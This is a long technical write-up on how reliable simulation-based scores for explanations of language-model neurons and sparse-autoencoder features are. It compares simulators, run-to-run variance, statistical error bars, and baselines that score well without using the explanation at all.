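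The two Laya models are open models that choose among fixed options, as Jev does. Given the same inputs as Jev, they did no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones. Changing the text layout didn't help. Chen draws no conclusion from this about such models in general. The comparison also doesn't show how far simulators have come since 2023, because it includes no current closed language model.

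#### Answer levels and question format

Chen also varied the number of levels that Jev could choose from, testing this on the neurons and on 49 sparse-autoencoder features. The features were scored on passages joined from short snippets. Chen's way of joining the snippets made the peaks easy to locate, so the absolute feature scores mean little, but the comparison between versions is still useful.

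| Levels | Score, 400 neurons | Score, 49 features | Tokens read per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.476 | 165 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0.497 | 97 |
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.502 | 69 |

Finer levels improved scores on the neurons. The coarse versions scored slightly higher on the features, but the differences could be due to chance. Even the two-level version gives graded predictions, because each prediction is an expected value.

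Leaving the token's text out of the question had a much larger effect. Jev still received the whole passage, with numbered tokens, but the question identified the token only by its number. With the same explanations and model, the two-level score on the features fell by about a third, from 0.502 to 0.341.

Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Jev had access to later text and GPT-4 didn't, but this probably doesn't explain the lead, since hiding that text on 100 of the neurons barely changed Jev's score.

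Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, but simulation with it costs more than that price suggests because each question repeats the wording of all the levels. With 100 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature, Chen puts the cost for 100,000 features at $2,222 with ten levels and $931 with two, compared with the estimated $3,600 for all-at-once simulation by a Llama model. Jev also lowers the cost of the alternative, yes-or-no judgements, which would be $58 for the same excerpts.

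### Better reading or better guessing

A stronger simulator may give an explanation a higher score because it applied the explanation more accurately or because it supplied something the explanation left out. For example, the medical neuron fires on "arrest" but not on "cardiac". A simulator that applies the explanation literally marks both words. If every scored phrase were like this one, half of its marks would be wrong and its score would be about 0.71. A simulator that accounts for neurons' tendency to respond at the end of a phrase would mark only "arrest" and score close to 1.

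In this case the extra knowledge seems harmless, because it applies to many neurons and repeating it in every explanation would be tedious. Still, a person without that knowledge would use the explanation to predict the neuron's activations less accurately than the score suggests.

If the simulator makes up for an explanation that is vague or wrong about a particular unit, the explanation gets credit for the simulator's guess. Training on thousands of real neurons gives a simulator plenty of practice at such guesses. Choi and colleagues' simulator also began as a copy of the subject model, so before fine-tuning it contained the neurons whose activations it would predict, and it may have learned to use them. Scoring the same explanations with a simulator trained from an unrelated model would be a good test of this.

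Jev's score fell from 0.197 to 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled, so it does not score well from general knowledge alone. But a simulator could need the right explanation as a hint and still infer much of the activation pattern itself. For example, "famous titles" might be enough for it to guess that the feature peaks on the first distinctive word, whereas an explanation about chess would give it no such hint. A wrong explanation can also mislead a simulator into marking the wrong tokens, so a run with no explanation might score higher than 0.017 and would be a fairer baseline.

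Differences between explanations' scores are more informative than their absolute scores. A simulator that fills in what an explanation leaves out should raise the scores of poor explanations more than those of good ones, narrowing the difference, while one that interprets explanations more accurately should widen it. GPT-3.5 did badly on this test in Lee and colleagues' experiments, where it missed a difference of almost a full rating point. That result favours stronger simulators, at least over very weak ones. Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator raised the average scores of automated and human explanations by about the same proportion, so those averages show no sign that it helped the worse set more. Both sets were fairly good, however, and a test with deliberately vague explanations would be more informative.

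Another safeguard is to use several simulators, as Poché and colleagues did for explanations of text classifiers. The types of explanation ranked similarly across three language models (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4). Concept-based explanations helped the simulators most, while highlighted input words and written rationales helped little or not at all. Poché and colleagues recommend scoring with more than one simulator and reporting effect sizes, since a statistically significant difference can still be tiny.

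If an explanation is meant for people, the best simulator would predict what a careful person would predict from it. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting such predictions from people and training a simulator on them. In 2023, OpenAI's simulators still predicted activations less accurately than people did, so a larger simulator was probably a better stand-in for a human reader. This no longer follows once a simulator outperforms people who have the same explanation, because some of its advantage may come from knowledge that isn't in the explanation.

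## July 2026: how much scores vary between runs

Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160 on the same 400 neurons, with one set of excerpts, one set of explanations and one pass of each simulator. Changing any of these would give different numbers, so it's hard to know whether the gap of 0.037 matters without knowing how much scores vary between runs.

Only some of the changes in score between runs are noise. New excerpts from the same corpus should change a score only by chance. But a new corpus may change it for a good reason, because a feature that fires on names of diseases in news articles may fire on computer viruses in program code. A new explainer writes a different explanation, and the score should reflect the difference. Rewording an explanation without changing its meaning should have no effect, and neither should sending the simulator the same prompt twice.

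Rerunning the same prompt is probably the smallest source of variation. When Chen had Jev score identical inputs again, fewer than 10% of the token-level predictions were exactly the same, but the changes were tiny, and the old and new predictions had a correlation of at least 0.995. A simulator that writes out sampled numbers could vary more, since its prediction for a token might jump from 0 to 5 between runs.

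### Error bars for one unit

Textbooks give a simple way to put an error bar on a correlation. It converts r to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n - 3) for n observations. The ends of the interval for z are then converted back to correlations. For a score of 0.16 on 640 tokens, this gives a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.23. That is probably much too narrow, because the formula assumes 640 independent observations with roughly bell-shaped values.

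Tokens in the same excerpt are not independent, because they share a topic and often a single event that makes the unit fire. The simulator's mistakes also cluster, since misreading one passage can make its predictions wrong for a whole run of tokens. Even a correlation of 0.05 between values in the same 64-token excerpt would make an average over 640 tokens about as uncertain as an average over 154 independent ones.

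Activations are also far from bell-shaped, and a few large ones can determine the score. For example, the explanation "'don't stop' in song lyrics" scored 0.77 because it covered three of the five firing tokens, one in each strong excerpt, and caused no false alarms. The textbook interval runs from 0.74 to 0.80, but the score depends on five hits or misses, and one more hit would have raised it to 0.89.

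Resampling whole excerpts gives a more honest interval. The method, known as a cluster bootstrap, draws five excerpts from the five strong ones, allowing repeats, and does the same with the random ones. It then recomputes the pooled correlation and repeats the process many times. In the example, the resamples would come out like this:

| Firing tokens found, out of five | Score | Share of resamples |
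| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | undefined | 1% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.63 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.77 | 35% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 26% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 8% |

The middle 95% of the scores run from 0.45 to 1. Resampling excerpts rather than individual tokens keeps neighbouring tokens together, so the interval reflects the dependence between them.

This interval is still rough because it's based on only five excerpts of each kind, and a resample can't contain an event missing from the original sample, such as a false alarm on "bus stop". The five strongest excerpts also aren't a random sample, so the interval measures how much the score depends on particular excerpts and is only a loose guide to the score another set would give.

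### How many units a comparison needs

Averages over many units are much more stable. Chen gives GPT-4's average of 0.160 a standard error of 0.010. A standard error is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of their number, so the scores of the 400 neurons have a standard deviation of 0.010 × √400 = 0.20, which is larger than the average. This spread reflects both real differences between neurons and the noise from scoring each neuron on only ten excerpts.

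The standard error doesn't include variation from what all 400 neurons share, such as the simulator, the prompt, the corpus and the rule for choosing excerpts. A different corpus could shift the average by much more than 0.010.

Now suppose that a researcher wants to compare two averages from separate sets of units, such as features from two sparse autoencoders. The usual design aims for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level. With a standard deviation s in each set, the number of units needed per set is

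$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

For s = 0.20 and δ = 0.02, this comes to about 1,570 units in each set.

Comparing two simulators on the same neurons takes far fewer, because a neuron that is hard for one simulator is usually hard for the other. Only the spread of the differences matters then, and the factor of 2 drops out of the formula. The difference between Jev and GPT-4 has a standard error of 0.0061, which implies a spread of 0.122 per neuron. Two versions of the same simulator agree even more closely:

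| Comparison | Spread | Units needed to detect 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two separate sets of neurons | 0.20 | 1,570 in each |
| Jev and GPT-4 on the same neurons | 0.122 | 290 |
| Jev with ten answer levels and with two, same neurons | 0.048 | 45 |

In Chen's pilot of 40 neurons, Jev led by 0.025, with a p-value of 0.27. The pilot was unlikely to settle the question because, by the same formula, 40 neurons give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.054 or more. The full run of 400 neurons had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.017.

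Comparisons between autoencoders can't use pairing, because feature 12 of one doesn't correspond to feature 12 of another. They therefore need the larger samples, and researchers often rely on automated scores to make them.

### Scoring the same features again

The most direct test of repeated scoring comes from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They studied sparse-autoencoder features from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The Pythia autoencoder has 16,384 features and the Apertus one, which they trained themselves, has 65,536. They sampled features at random and kept those that fired strongly enough somewhere in the corpus, aiming for about 250 per experiment. Gemini Flash, a fast commercial model from Google, was the simulator in every experiment and wrote most of the explanations.

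Each experiment changed one part of the procedure. The draw experiment picked ten texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most, and repeated this five times, with a new explanation for each draw. The corpus experiment used 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each of four sources: the Pile (the mixed text collection used to train both autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia and program code from GitHub. The explainer experiment compared Gemini Flash with GPT-4o-mini on the same texts. For the wording experiment, Gemini Flash wrote three paraphrases of each explanation, and the test texts stayed the same.

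They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The between-feature variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the within-feature variance measures how much one feature's score changes from run to run. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.2 and repeated scores of the same feature differ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8. The ICC is 1 if each feature gets the same score in every run, and 0 if a feature's score in one run gives no information about its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of at least 0.75 as good.

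These are the results for simulation scores:

| What changed | Versions | ICC, Pythia-160M | ICC, Apertus-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of texts | 5 | -0.021 | -0.049 |
| Corpus | 4 | 0.028 | 0.155 |
| Explainer | 2 | 0.568 | 0.435 |
| Wording | 4 | 0.860 | 0.930 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affects which features score well, but a new draw of texts from the same corpus leaves no agreement about which ones do. The ten best-scoring features show the same pattern. Between two wordings, about seven of the ten stayed the same on Pythia and about nine on Apertus. Between the two explainers, four stayed the same on Pythia and three on Apertus. Between two draws or two corpora, fewer than one stayed the same, as expected from random selection.

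The wording result may be slightly inflated, because Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and simulated the activations. With GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser on Pythia, the ICC was 0.797. If four different wordings get nearly the same score, four identical prompts presumably would too, which limits how much the simulator's own randomness can contribute.

A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may respond to different things in different kinds of text, and each feature had a separate explanation for each corpus. For example, one Pythia feature scored 0.813 on the Pile with the explanation "descriptions of products, services, or technical processes" and 0.444 on Wikipedia with "disclosures, revelations, or directives". But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text, so they attribute at least some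 of the instability to noise.

They also divided the variance by source. The draw accounts for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores in the main text, but 50% in the appendix, with a 95% interval from 46% to 54%. The corpus is second in the appendix at 38%, and the type of autoencoder accounts for 2%. These shares add up to about 100% without including differences between individual features, so they seem to divide up only the variance due to experimental conditions, not all the variation in scores.

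Either figure supports the paper's main conclusion that the choice of procedure affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. On Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from 0.602 for Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, to 0.756 for standard ones. On Apertus, the Matryoshka autoencoder had the highest average of the three types, so a researcher who tested only one model would have drawn a conclusion that didn't hold for the other.

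### One number per text

The paper describes simulation as OpenAI did, with a prediction for every token and a correlation over tokens. But in the prompt printed in its appendix, the simulator is given an explanation and several texts and told to return one number from 0 to 10 for each text. The reported number of model calls is consistent with this prompt, since it comes to about five per feature and draw, enough for one explanation and one call for each of the paper's four scoring methods.

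If van der Ben and colleagues used the printed prompt, their score is a correlation across texts. A simulator would score well by predicting which texts activate the feature most, without identifying the right token in any of them. They would then have tested a related but different measure from the one OpenAI introduced.

It would also be a much noisier measure, because each score would be calculated from only a few points. Each draw contained ten texts, though the simulator's prompt doesn't fix the number. The standard error of a correlation near 0 is about 0.33 with ten texts and about 0.23 with 20. Within each draw on Pythia, the features' scores had a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.35. Chance alone could produce that much spread even if all the features were equally easy to explain, and the ICC would then be close to 0.

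One feature shows that the texts caused much of the instability. It responds to algebra, and three of its five draws have the same printed explanation, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", but score 0.251, 0.729 and -0.008. The other two draws have very similar explanations and score 0.498 and -0.177. Changes in the explanation can't account for these differences, so they must come mainly from the texts or the way the simulator handled them.

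Chance can't be the whole story, however. These are the average scores for each draw:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.206 | 0.151 |
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.459 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.085 |
| 4 | -0.124 | -0.128 |

The averages on Pythia differ by up to 0.65, although independent random draws with 239 features should give averages within a few hundredths of one another. The differences follow almost the same pattern on two unrelated models. The paper says average scores are stable across most conditions, but this is clearly an exception.

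A shared random seed might explain the pattern. If draw 4 picked the same ranks from every feature's top 100 and listed them in the same order, any bias in the simulator would push all the scores in the same direction. For example, a simulator that tends to give later texts higher numbers would produce low scores whenever the strongest texts came first. The paper doesn't discuss this, and checking it would require the texts and predictions for each draw.

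The ICC for draws counts such a shift as disagreement, even though it doesn't change the order of the features. A rough correction for the shift, based on the published averages and standard deviations, gives an ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very low. The shift doesn't affect the overlap between top tens, which was no better than chance. So the shift inflates the share of variance attributed to the draw, but it doesn't explain why the ranking fails to repeat.

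### Much steadier scores from the same kind of test

Chen's results suggest the opposite. They cover 49 sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, with Jev as the simulator, making a prediction for every token. One set of texts consisted of the short snippets that Neuronpedia stores for each feature, usually 25 of 17 tokens each. The other had ten 64-token windows of ordinary web text per feature, five in which the feature fired and five random ones.

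Split-half reliability measures how consistently features score on different texts from the same set. Each feature's texts are split into two halves, the feature is scored on each half, and the two lists of scores are correlated across features. Chen reports 0.925 for the snippets and 0.888 for the windows. Chen doesn't say whether these figures were corrected for the smaller size of the halves, but either way, a feature that scored well on one half usually scored well on the other.

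The scores were much less reliable for choosing between explanations of the same feature. Neuronpedia had 105 explanations for the 49 features, mostly two for each, and Jev scored all of them on both sets of texts. The same explanation scored highest on both sets for 36 of the 49 features (73%), compared with about 48% expected by chance. The top explanation changed for the other 13, possibly because snippets differ from ordinary text.

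To check this, Chen split each set randomly in half 2,000 times. The best explanation differed between two halves of the same set 25% of the time for one set and 31% for the other. It differed between halves of different sets 29% of the time, so changing the kind of text made no visible difference beyond the ordinary noise. Chen concludes that ten windows per feature are too few to rank rival explanations.

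A score can reliably distinguish features but not explanations of the same feature, because reliability depends on how much the things being compared differ. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of 0.06. If features differ with a standard deviation of 0.20, the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0036), or about 0.92. If explanations of the same feature typically differ with a standard deviation of 0.04, the reliability is about 0.31. Scoring both explanations on the same texts removes some of the noise, but not the noise from one explanation happening to suit those texts better.

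This matters for pipelines that generate many explanations and keep the best, as Choi and colleagues did with 25 candidates per neuron direction. On a small sample of text, the choice among the good candidates is close to arbitrary, because the winner is often one of several similar explanations and scored highest by chance. Selection still rejects the bad candidates, so the winners' average score can be well above that of a typical candidate.

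### What could reconcile the two papers

The ICC near 0 and the split-half reliability near 0.9 most likely differ because the two papers measured different things. Jev predicted several hundred tokens per feature, including many on which the feature was inactive. If Gemini Flash gave one number for each of 10 or 20 texts, its scores averaged out mistakes over far fewer data points. Tokens in the same excerpt are dependent, so Jev's advantage is smaller than the token counts suggest, but each excerpt still tests whether the simulator can find the peak activation.

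The texts may also have covered different ranges of activation. Chen's sets combined texts where the feature fired with texts where it didn't, which a good simulator can tell apart fairly easily. If van der Ben and colleagues tested on draws from the top 100, the simulator had to rank texts that all activated the feature strongly, and an explanation like "formal or technical documents" gives it almost no basis for doing so. In the corpus experiment, which used each feature's ten strongest texts instead of a draw from the top 100, the average score on the Pile was 0.705, compared with 0.19 over the five draws. Such a large drop suggests that the draws posed a different task.

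The studies also used different statistics. A shift that affects all features equally doesn't change a correlation between halves, but it counts as error in the ICC for draws. Chen also kept each feature's explanation fixed, whereas the other study used a new one for each draw. The algebra feature suggests that changing explanations were not the main problem, but the explainer experiment shows that they can matter, because changing only the explainer reduced the ICC to 0.568 and 0.435.

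Finally, the papers used different subject models, features and simulators, and 49 features is a small sample. It would be easy to tell most of these possible causes apart by repeating the five draws with fixed explanations, token-by-token predictions and a separate random seed for each feature. Until someone does this, the results are good evidence that one particular way of computing the score is unreliable, but much weaker evidence about simulation scoring as OpenAI defined it.

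The wording experiment also doesn't measure how much scores depend on the choice of texts. All four wordings were tested on the same texts, so any luck in that choice affected them equally. A score can be almost perfectly repeatable on ten texts and still poorly predict the score on another ten.

### Getting more from each prediction

Scoring more texts reduces the noise that comes from which texts happen to be drawn, but each text requires a simulator call or a human rating. Importance sampling gets the same precision from fewer texts by choosing them more carefully. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, developed it for paid raters who judge whether an image contains the concept in a neuron's explanation.

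A small uniform sample may miss a rare concept altogether, as it may miss a rare feature in text. The correlation over the whole dataset is the average of one product per image:

$$h(x) = \frac{(a(x) - \mu_a)(c(x) - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, c(x) shows whether the concept is present, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over the dataset. Images with a large positive or negative value of this product contribute most to the correlation. The estimate is most precise if the chance of picking an image is proportional to the absolute value of its product.

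An image that is 30 times more likely to be picked than under uniform sampling then gets a weight of 1/30. But c(x) is what the raters are supposed to find out, so Oikarinen and colleagues first use SigLIP, the image-and-text model, to guess it. The guess only affects which images the raters see, so a wrong guess makes the estimate noisier but not systematically too high or too low.

They tested this on neurons whose explanations matched labels in the dataset, so they knew the true correlation. Importance sampling needed around 30 times fewer images than uniform sampling to reach the same error, both in simulations and in a small study with real raters. Sampling by activation alone did worse than sampling that also used SigLIP, but still much better than uniform sampling.

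Rater mistakes also add noise, and they are especially harmful for rare concepts. The raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, if 50 of 50,000 images contain a concept, raters would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. Oikarinen and colleagues combine the ratings for each image with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, one "yes" raises the probability to only about 6%, two raise it to 31% and three to 75%. Using SigLIP's guess as the prior reduced the number of ratings needed by roughly another factor of five.

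The main study used 90 images per explanation and two raters per image, which cost 72 cents. The expected error in the estimated correlation was about 12% of its true value with SigLIP's prior and 16% with a uniform one. This is accurate enough for averages, but the number of neurons still limits what can be concluded from them. On 100 neurons of ResNet-50, the best method scored 0.178 and the next best 0.158 with the uniform prior, each with a standard error of just over 0.01. Based on those standard errors alone, the difference could easily be due to chance, although a paired comparison on the same neurons might have been clearer.

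The same approach should work for language-model simulators. The true activation of every token is already available, and a small simulator could make initial predictions to help choose which excerpts a larger one scores. Sampling by activation alone would mostly miss texts where a broad explanation leads the simulator to predict activation that doesn't occur. Researchers would have to select whole excerpts, so each excerpt's chance of selection should reflect all its tokens.

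### What to report with a score

van der Ben and colleagues propose a short checklist for papers that publish scores. It asks for:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent draws, with a warning if there was only one
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features.

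They also suggest checking stability before interpreting a difference in scores. Researchers repeat the scoring several times, changing only the draw, and look for an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between top-ranked features of at least twice the chance level. The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 239 features, two random top tens share 0.4 features on average, so two top tens with one feature in common would pass.

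If a score fails the check, averaging over several draws can help, as long as the errors in different draws are independent. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k draws is kρ / (1 + (k - 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of a single draw. With the corrected value of 0.12 for Pythia, five draws would give a reliability of about 0.41, and reaching 0.75 would take 22 draws. Putting more texts into each draw or predicting every token would then make more sense.

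The checklist leaves out the simulator, which the study kept fixed but which changes scores considerably. It also leaves out the number of units, the standard error, and whether different units share a random seed. It should also include the exact prompt and whether the correlation is computed over tokens or over texts, which readers of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* can find out only by comparing its description with its appendix.

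## October 2026: scores that can be had without the explanation

A score can repeat almost exactly from run to run and still have little to do with the explanation. For example, if every unit's peak falls in the middle of the excerpt, anyone who always marks the middle token will score well on every unit. Chen looked for patterns like this in public scoring data and published the results in a preprint dated 30 October 2026.

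Chen calls a prediction rule explanation-free if it uses only how the test items were built, such as a token's position or the excerpt it belongs to, and not the explanation or the words of the text. This excludes a simulator's guess that a neuron is more likely to fire on "seminal" than on "of", because that guess depends on the words. Researchers who study language benchmarks use similar baselines. For example, to check a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they train a model on the second sentence alone and measure how often it answers correctly.

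A better correlation measure wouldn't solve this problem. Pearson correlation passed the sanity checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, but those checks tested whether the score changed when the labels were altered. If a token's activation can be predicted from its position, any reasonable measure will give a high score to a rule that uses position.

### Splitting the score

The pooled correlation rewards a simulator for predicting which excerpts are active and for predicting which tokens are active within them. Chen separates the two using a standard identity. Let $a_{st}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of excerpt $s$, $\bar{a}_s$ the average activation in that excerpt, and $\bar{a}$ the average over all tokens. Each token's difference from the overall average has two parts:

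$$a_{st} - \bar{a} = (a_{st} - \bar{a}_s) + (\bar{a}_s - \bar{a})$$

The first bracket is the token's difference from its excerpt's average, and the second is the excerpt's difference from the overall average. The predictions $\hat{a}_{st}$ split the same way.

The numerator of the correlation multiplies the two differences for each token and adds up the products. With both differences split, this gives four sums, but the two that mix a within-excerpt part with a between-excerpt part are zero. Within any excerpt, the differences from its own average add up to zero, and multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change that. Dividing the remaining two sums by the usual denominator gives

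$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)} + \eta\,\hat{\eta}\,r_b$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's own average from both. $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted excerpt averages, with longer excerpts counting for more. $\eta$ measures how much of the variation in the true activations lies between excerpts. Its square is what remains of the total after subtracting the share that lies within them:

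$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st} - \bar{a}_s)^2}{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st} - \bar{a})^2}$$

$\hat{\eta}$ is the same quantity for the predictions.

The earlier example shows how this works. Its two four-token excerpts had true activations of (0, 0, 8, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) and predictions of (0, 1, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 0), and the pooled correlation was 0.73.

| | True activations | Predictions | Product |
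| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within excerpts | 48 | 43.5 | 34 |
| Between excerpts | 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 36 |

The first two columns are sums of squared differences, and the last is the sum of products. The denominator is √(56 × 44), or about 49.6, so the within-excerpt term of the score is 34 / 49.6 = 0.69 and the between-excerpt term is 2 / 49.6 = 0.04. The simulator gave the active excerpt a higher average than the silent one, so $r_b$ is 1, but the averages, 1.75 and 1.25, are so close that the between-excerpt term is small.

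On ordinary web text, Jev's average score across 49 sparse-autoencoder features was 0.331. The within-excerpt part was 0.285 and the between-excerpt part was 0.045 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding), so most of the score came from finding the right tokens within excerpts.

### What OpenAI's excerpts allow

If a predictor gives every token in an excerpt the same value, the within-excerpt part of its score is zero and $\hat{\eta}$ is 1, so its score is $r_b\eta$. This can't exceed $\eta$, and it reaches $\eta$ if each prediction is the excerpt's true average activation.

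OpenAI's mix of strong and random excerpts guarantees large differences between excerpts. Chen computed what these differences are worth on the sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons:

| Prediction | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Each excerpt's true average activation | 0.288 |
| 1 throughout the five excerpts listed first, 0 in the rest | 0.227 |
| GPT-4's simulator | 0.160 |
| 1 on the middle token of every excerpt, 0 elsewhere | 0.004 |

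The top row is an upper limit rather than a usable rule, because it requires the true activations. The second row requires only the order of the excerpts in the file. OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first for every neuron, and marking every token in those five scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

This crude rule marks 320 tokens per neuron, and most of them are inactive. If a neuron fired equally strongly on one token in each of the five strong excerpts and nowhere else, the rule would score only 0.09. If it fired on six tokens in each, the rule would score 0.22. The average of 0.227 therefore suggests that many of these neurons are active on several tokens in their strong excerpts. That is enough for the rule to beat the simulators because they score so low.

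Chen came up with the order rule after looking at the data, which normally calls for caution. That matters less here because the rule follows directly from how OpenAI built the files and has no settings to tune.

GPT-4 couldn't see the order of the excerpts, because the simulator received each one in a separate prompt. The comparison shows what a predictor could score on these excerpts without the explanation, but it is no evidence that GPT-4 made its predictions this way. GPT-4's average $r_w$ was 0.143, so it partly succeeded at finding the right tokens within excerpts. A pooled score of 0.160 wouldn't have shown this on its own, because predictions that were only roughly right about whole excerpts could have scored the same.

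The objection is weaker for the neurons with the highest scores. Excerpt-level predictions can reach 0.8 only if a neuron's $\eta$ is at least 0.8, which means that at least 64% of the variance in its activations lies between excerpts. That could happen for a neuron that stays on throughout French text, but not for one that fires on a single word.

### Jev's lead over GPT-4

The split also changes how to interpret Jev's higher score on the 400 neurons. Of the 0.037 lead, only 0.010 comes from within excerpts and 0.027 from between them.

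| Average over 400 neurons | GPT-4 | Jev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation score | 0.160 | 0.197 |
| $r_w$, tokens within excerpts | 0.143 | 0.165 |
| $r_b$, excerpt averages | 0.270 | 0.322 |
| $\hat{\eta}$, spread of predicted averages | 0.296 | 0.393 |

The true activations are the same for both simulators, so $\eta$ is the same too. Jev ranks the excerpts somewhat better and also makes larger distinctions between them, and the between part multiplies these two advantages. The split holds for each neuron separately, so multiplying the averages in the table doesn't give the exact contributions. The larger spread also limits Jev's gain in the within part, because a higher $\hat{\eta}$ shrinks the factor $1-\hat{\eta}^2$ under the square root. This is one reason Jev's lead of 0.022 in $r_w$ adds only 0.010 to its score.

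Jev's answer scale may explain the larger spread. Several of its levels describe faint or weak connections to the explanation, so Jev might give slightly higher values to every token of a text on the right topic. OpenAI's solved examples, by contrast, teach GPT-4 that nearly all tokens should get 0. Chen didn't test whether the scale causes the larger spread.

Jev's lead is still real. Jev needs the right explanation to recognise which excerpts are relevant, as its low score with shuffled explanations showed. But predicting every token is meant to test an explanation in detail, and a yes-or-no judgement on each excerpt could probably have captured much of Jev's advantage with a fraction of the compute.

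### Peaks in the middle of the snippet

Chen found a different cue in the short snippets that Neuronpedia stores for each feature, which is the position of the peak. Neuronpedia cuts these snippets around the peak, which is convenient for readers but lets a simulator in a test locate the peak without the explanation. For example, the strongest snippet for a feature that responds to record-breaking is about a man who set a world record for visiting London stations. It is 17 tokens long, and the peak is on "record", the ninth. A snippet for another feature mentions "record prices" for cream and butter, and its peak is also on the ninth of 17 tokens.

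Chen checked 500 random features from an autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 small. Activation peaked on the centre token in 91.3% of the snippets where the feature fired. Predicting 1 on the centre token and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.732.

A formula shows why the score is so high. If the feature fires only on centre tokens, the rule's score is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

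where $\pi$ is the share of tokens that are centre tokens (here 1/17) and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the centre activations divided by their mean. Nothing in the formula depends on what the feature responds to. Suppose that a feature has the same peak in 20 snippets and is silent in another five, a typical mix for these data. Then $\kappa^2$ is 0.25 and the rule scores 0.89. Real features also fire on neighbouring tokens and have peaks of different heights, which brings the average down to 0.732.

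Simulators that used the explanation scored lower. On the 49 features that Chen later tested on web text, Jev scored 0.478 on the stored snippets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.386 on the same kind of data. Jev doesn't seem to have relied on always marking the centre, because that would have worked equally well with any explanation, and Jev kept only 6% of its score when the explanations were shuffled.

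A rule that ignores the explanation can still earn the within-excerpt part of the score. The centre rule marks one token in each excerpt, so its average prediction is the same for all excerpts of the same length, and its entire score comes from differences within excerpts. The score from OpenAI's file order comes entirely from differences between excerpts.

Some runs lack the cue. Newer Neuronpedia runs for a Gemma model use 127-token windows with the peak in any position, and the centre rule scores 0.003 on them. In delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, the cue's presence depends on a setting. By default the peaks are spread out and marking a fixed position scores about zero, but with centred windows it scores 0.466. The setting is easy to get wrong because the version Chen examined centres the windows when the "center examples" option is off.

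#### A scorer trained on the snippets

A simulator trained on such data can learn the cue, even if a ready-made simulator ignores it. Chen trained a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) on the explanations and stored snippets of 360 features to predict which tokens a feature fires on. It scored 0.526 on 100 features it hadn't been trained on, which is higher than Jev's score on a similar set and would look like a success.

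Chen then trained the same model with the explanation left blank throughout. This version scored 0.438, or 83% of the full model's score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only the gain over a model trained without explanations, which is 0.088 here. On ordinary web text, the full model's score fell by 63%, to 0.193.

The test Chen had specified in advance gave a more favourable result. Blanking out the explanations only after training cut the score to 12% of its original value, which suggests that the model relied heavily on them. But the model had never seen a blank explanation, so it may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. The version trained without explanations is the better comparison because it shows what a model can learn from the texts alone. That includes both the position cue and general knowledge of which words tend to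 activate features, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Anyone who trains simulators as Choi and colleagues did could run into the same problem. Their training excerpts were different and may not have had this cue, but they didn't report results for a simulator trained without explanations.

### Windows cut at random offsets

Chen first tried to remove the cue by joining four snippets into a longer passage and measuring the activations again, but each peak was still at the centre of its original snippet. Marking those four positions scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

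The second attempt used fresh text from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Chen ran GPT-2 small and its autoencoder on chunks of these pages to find places where each feature fired. For each feature, Chen cut 64-token windows around five of these places, with the peak at a uniformly random position in each window, and added five random windows. One feature had only eight windows, so the 49 features had 488 in total.

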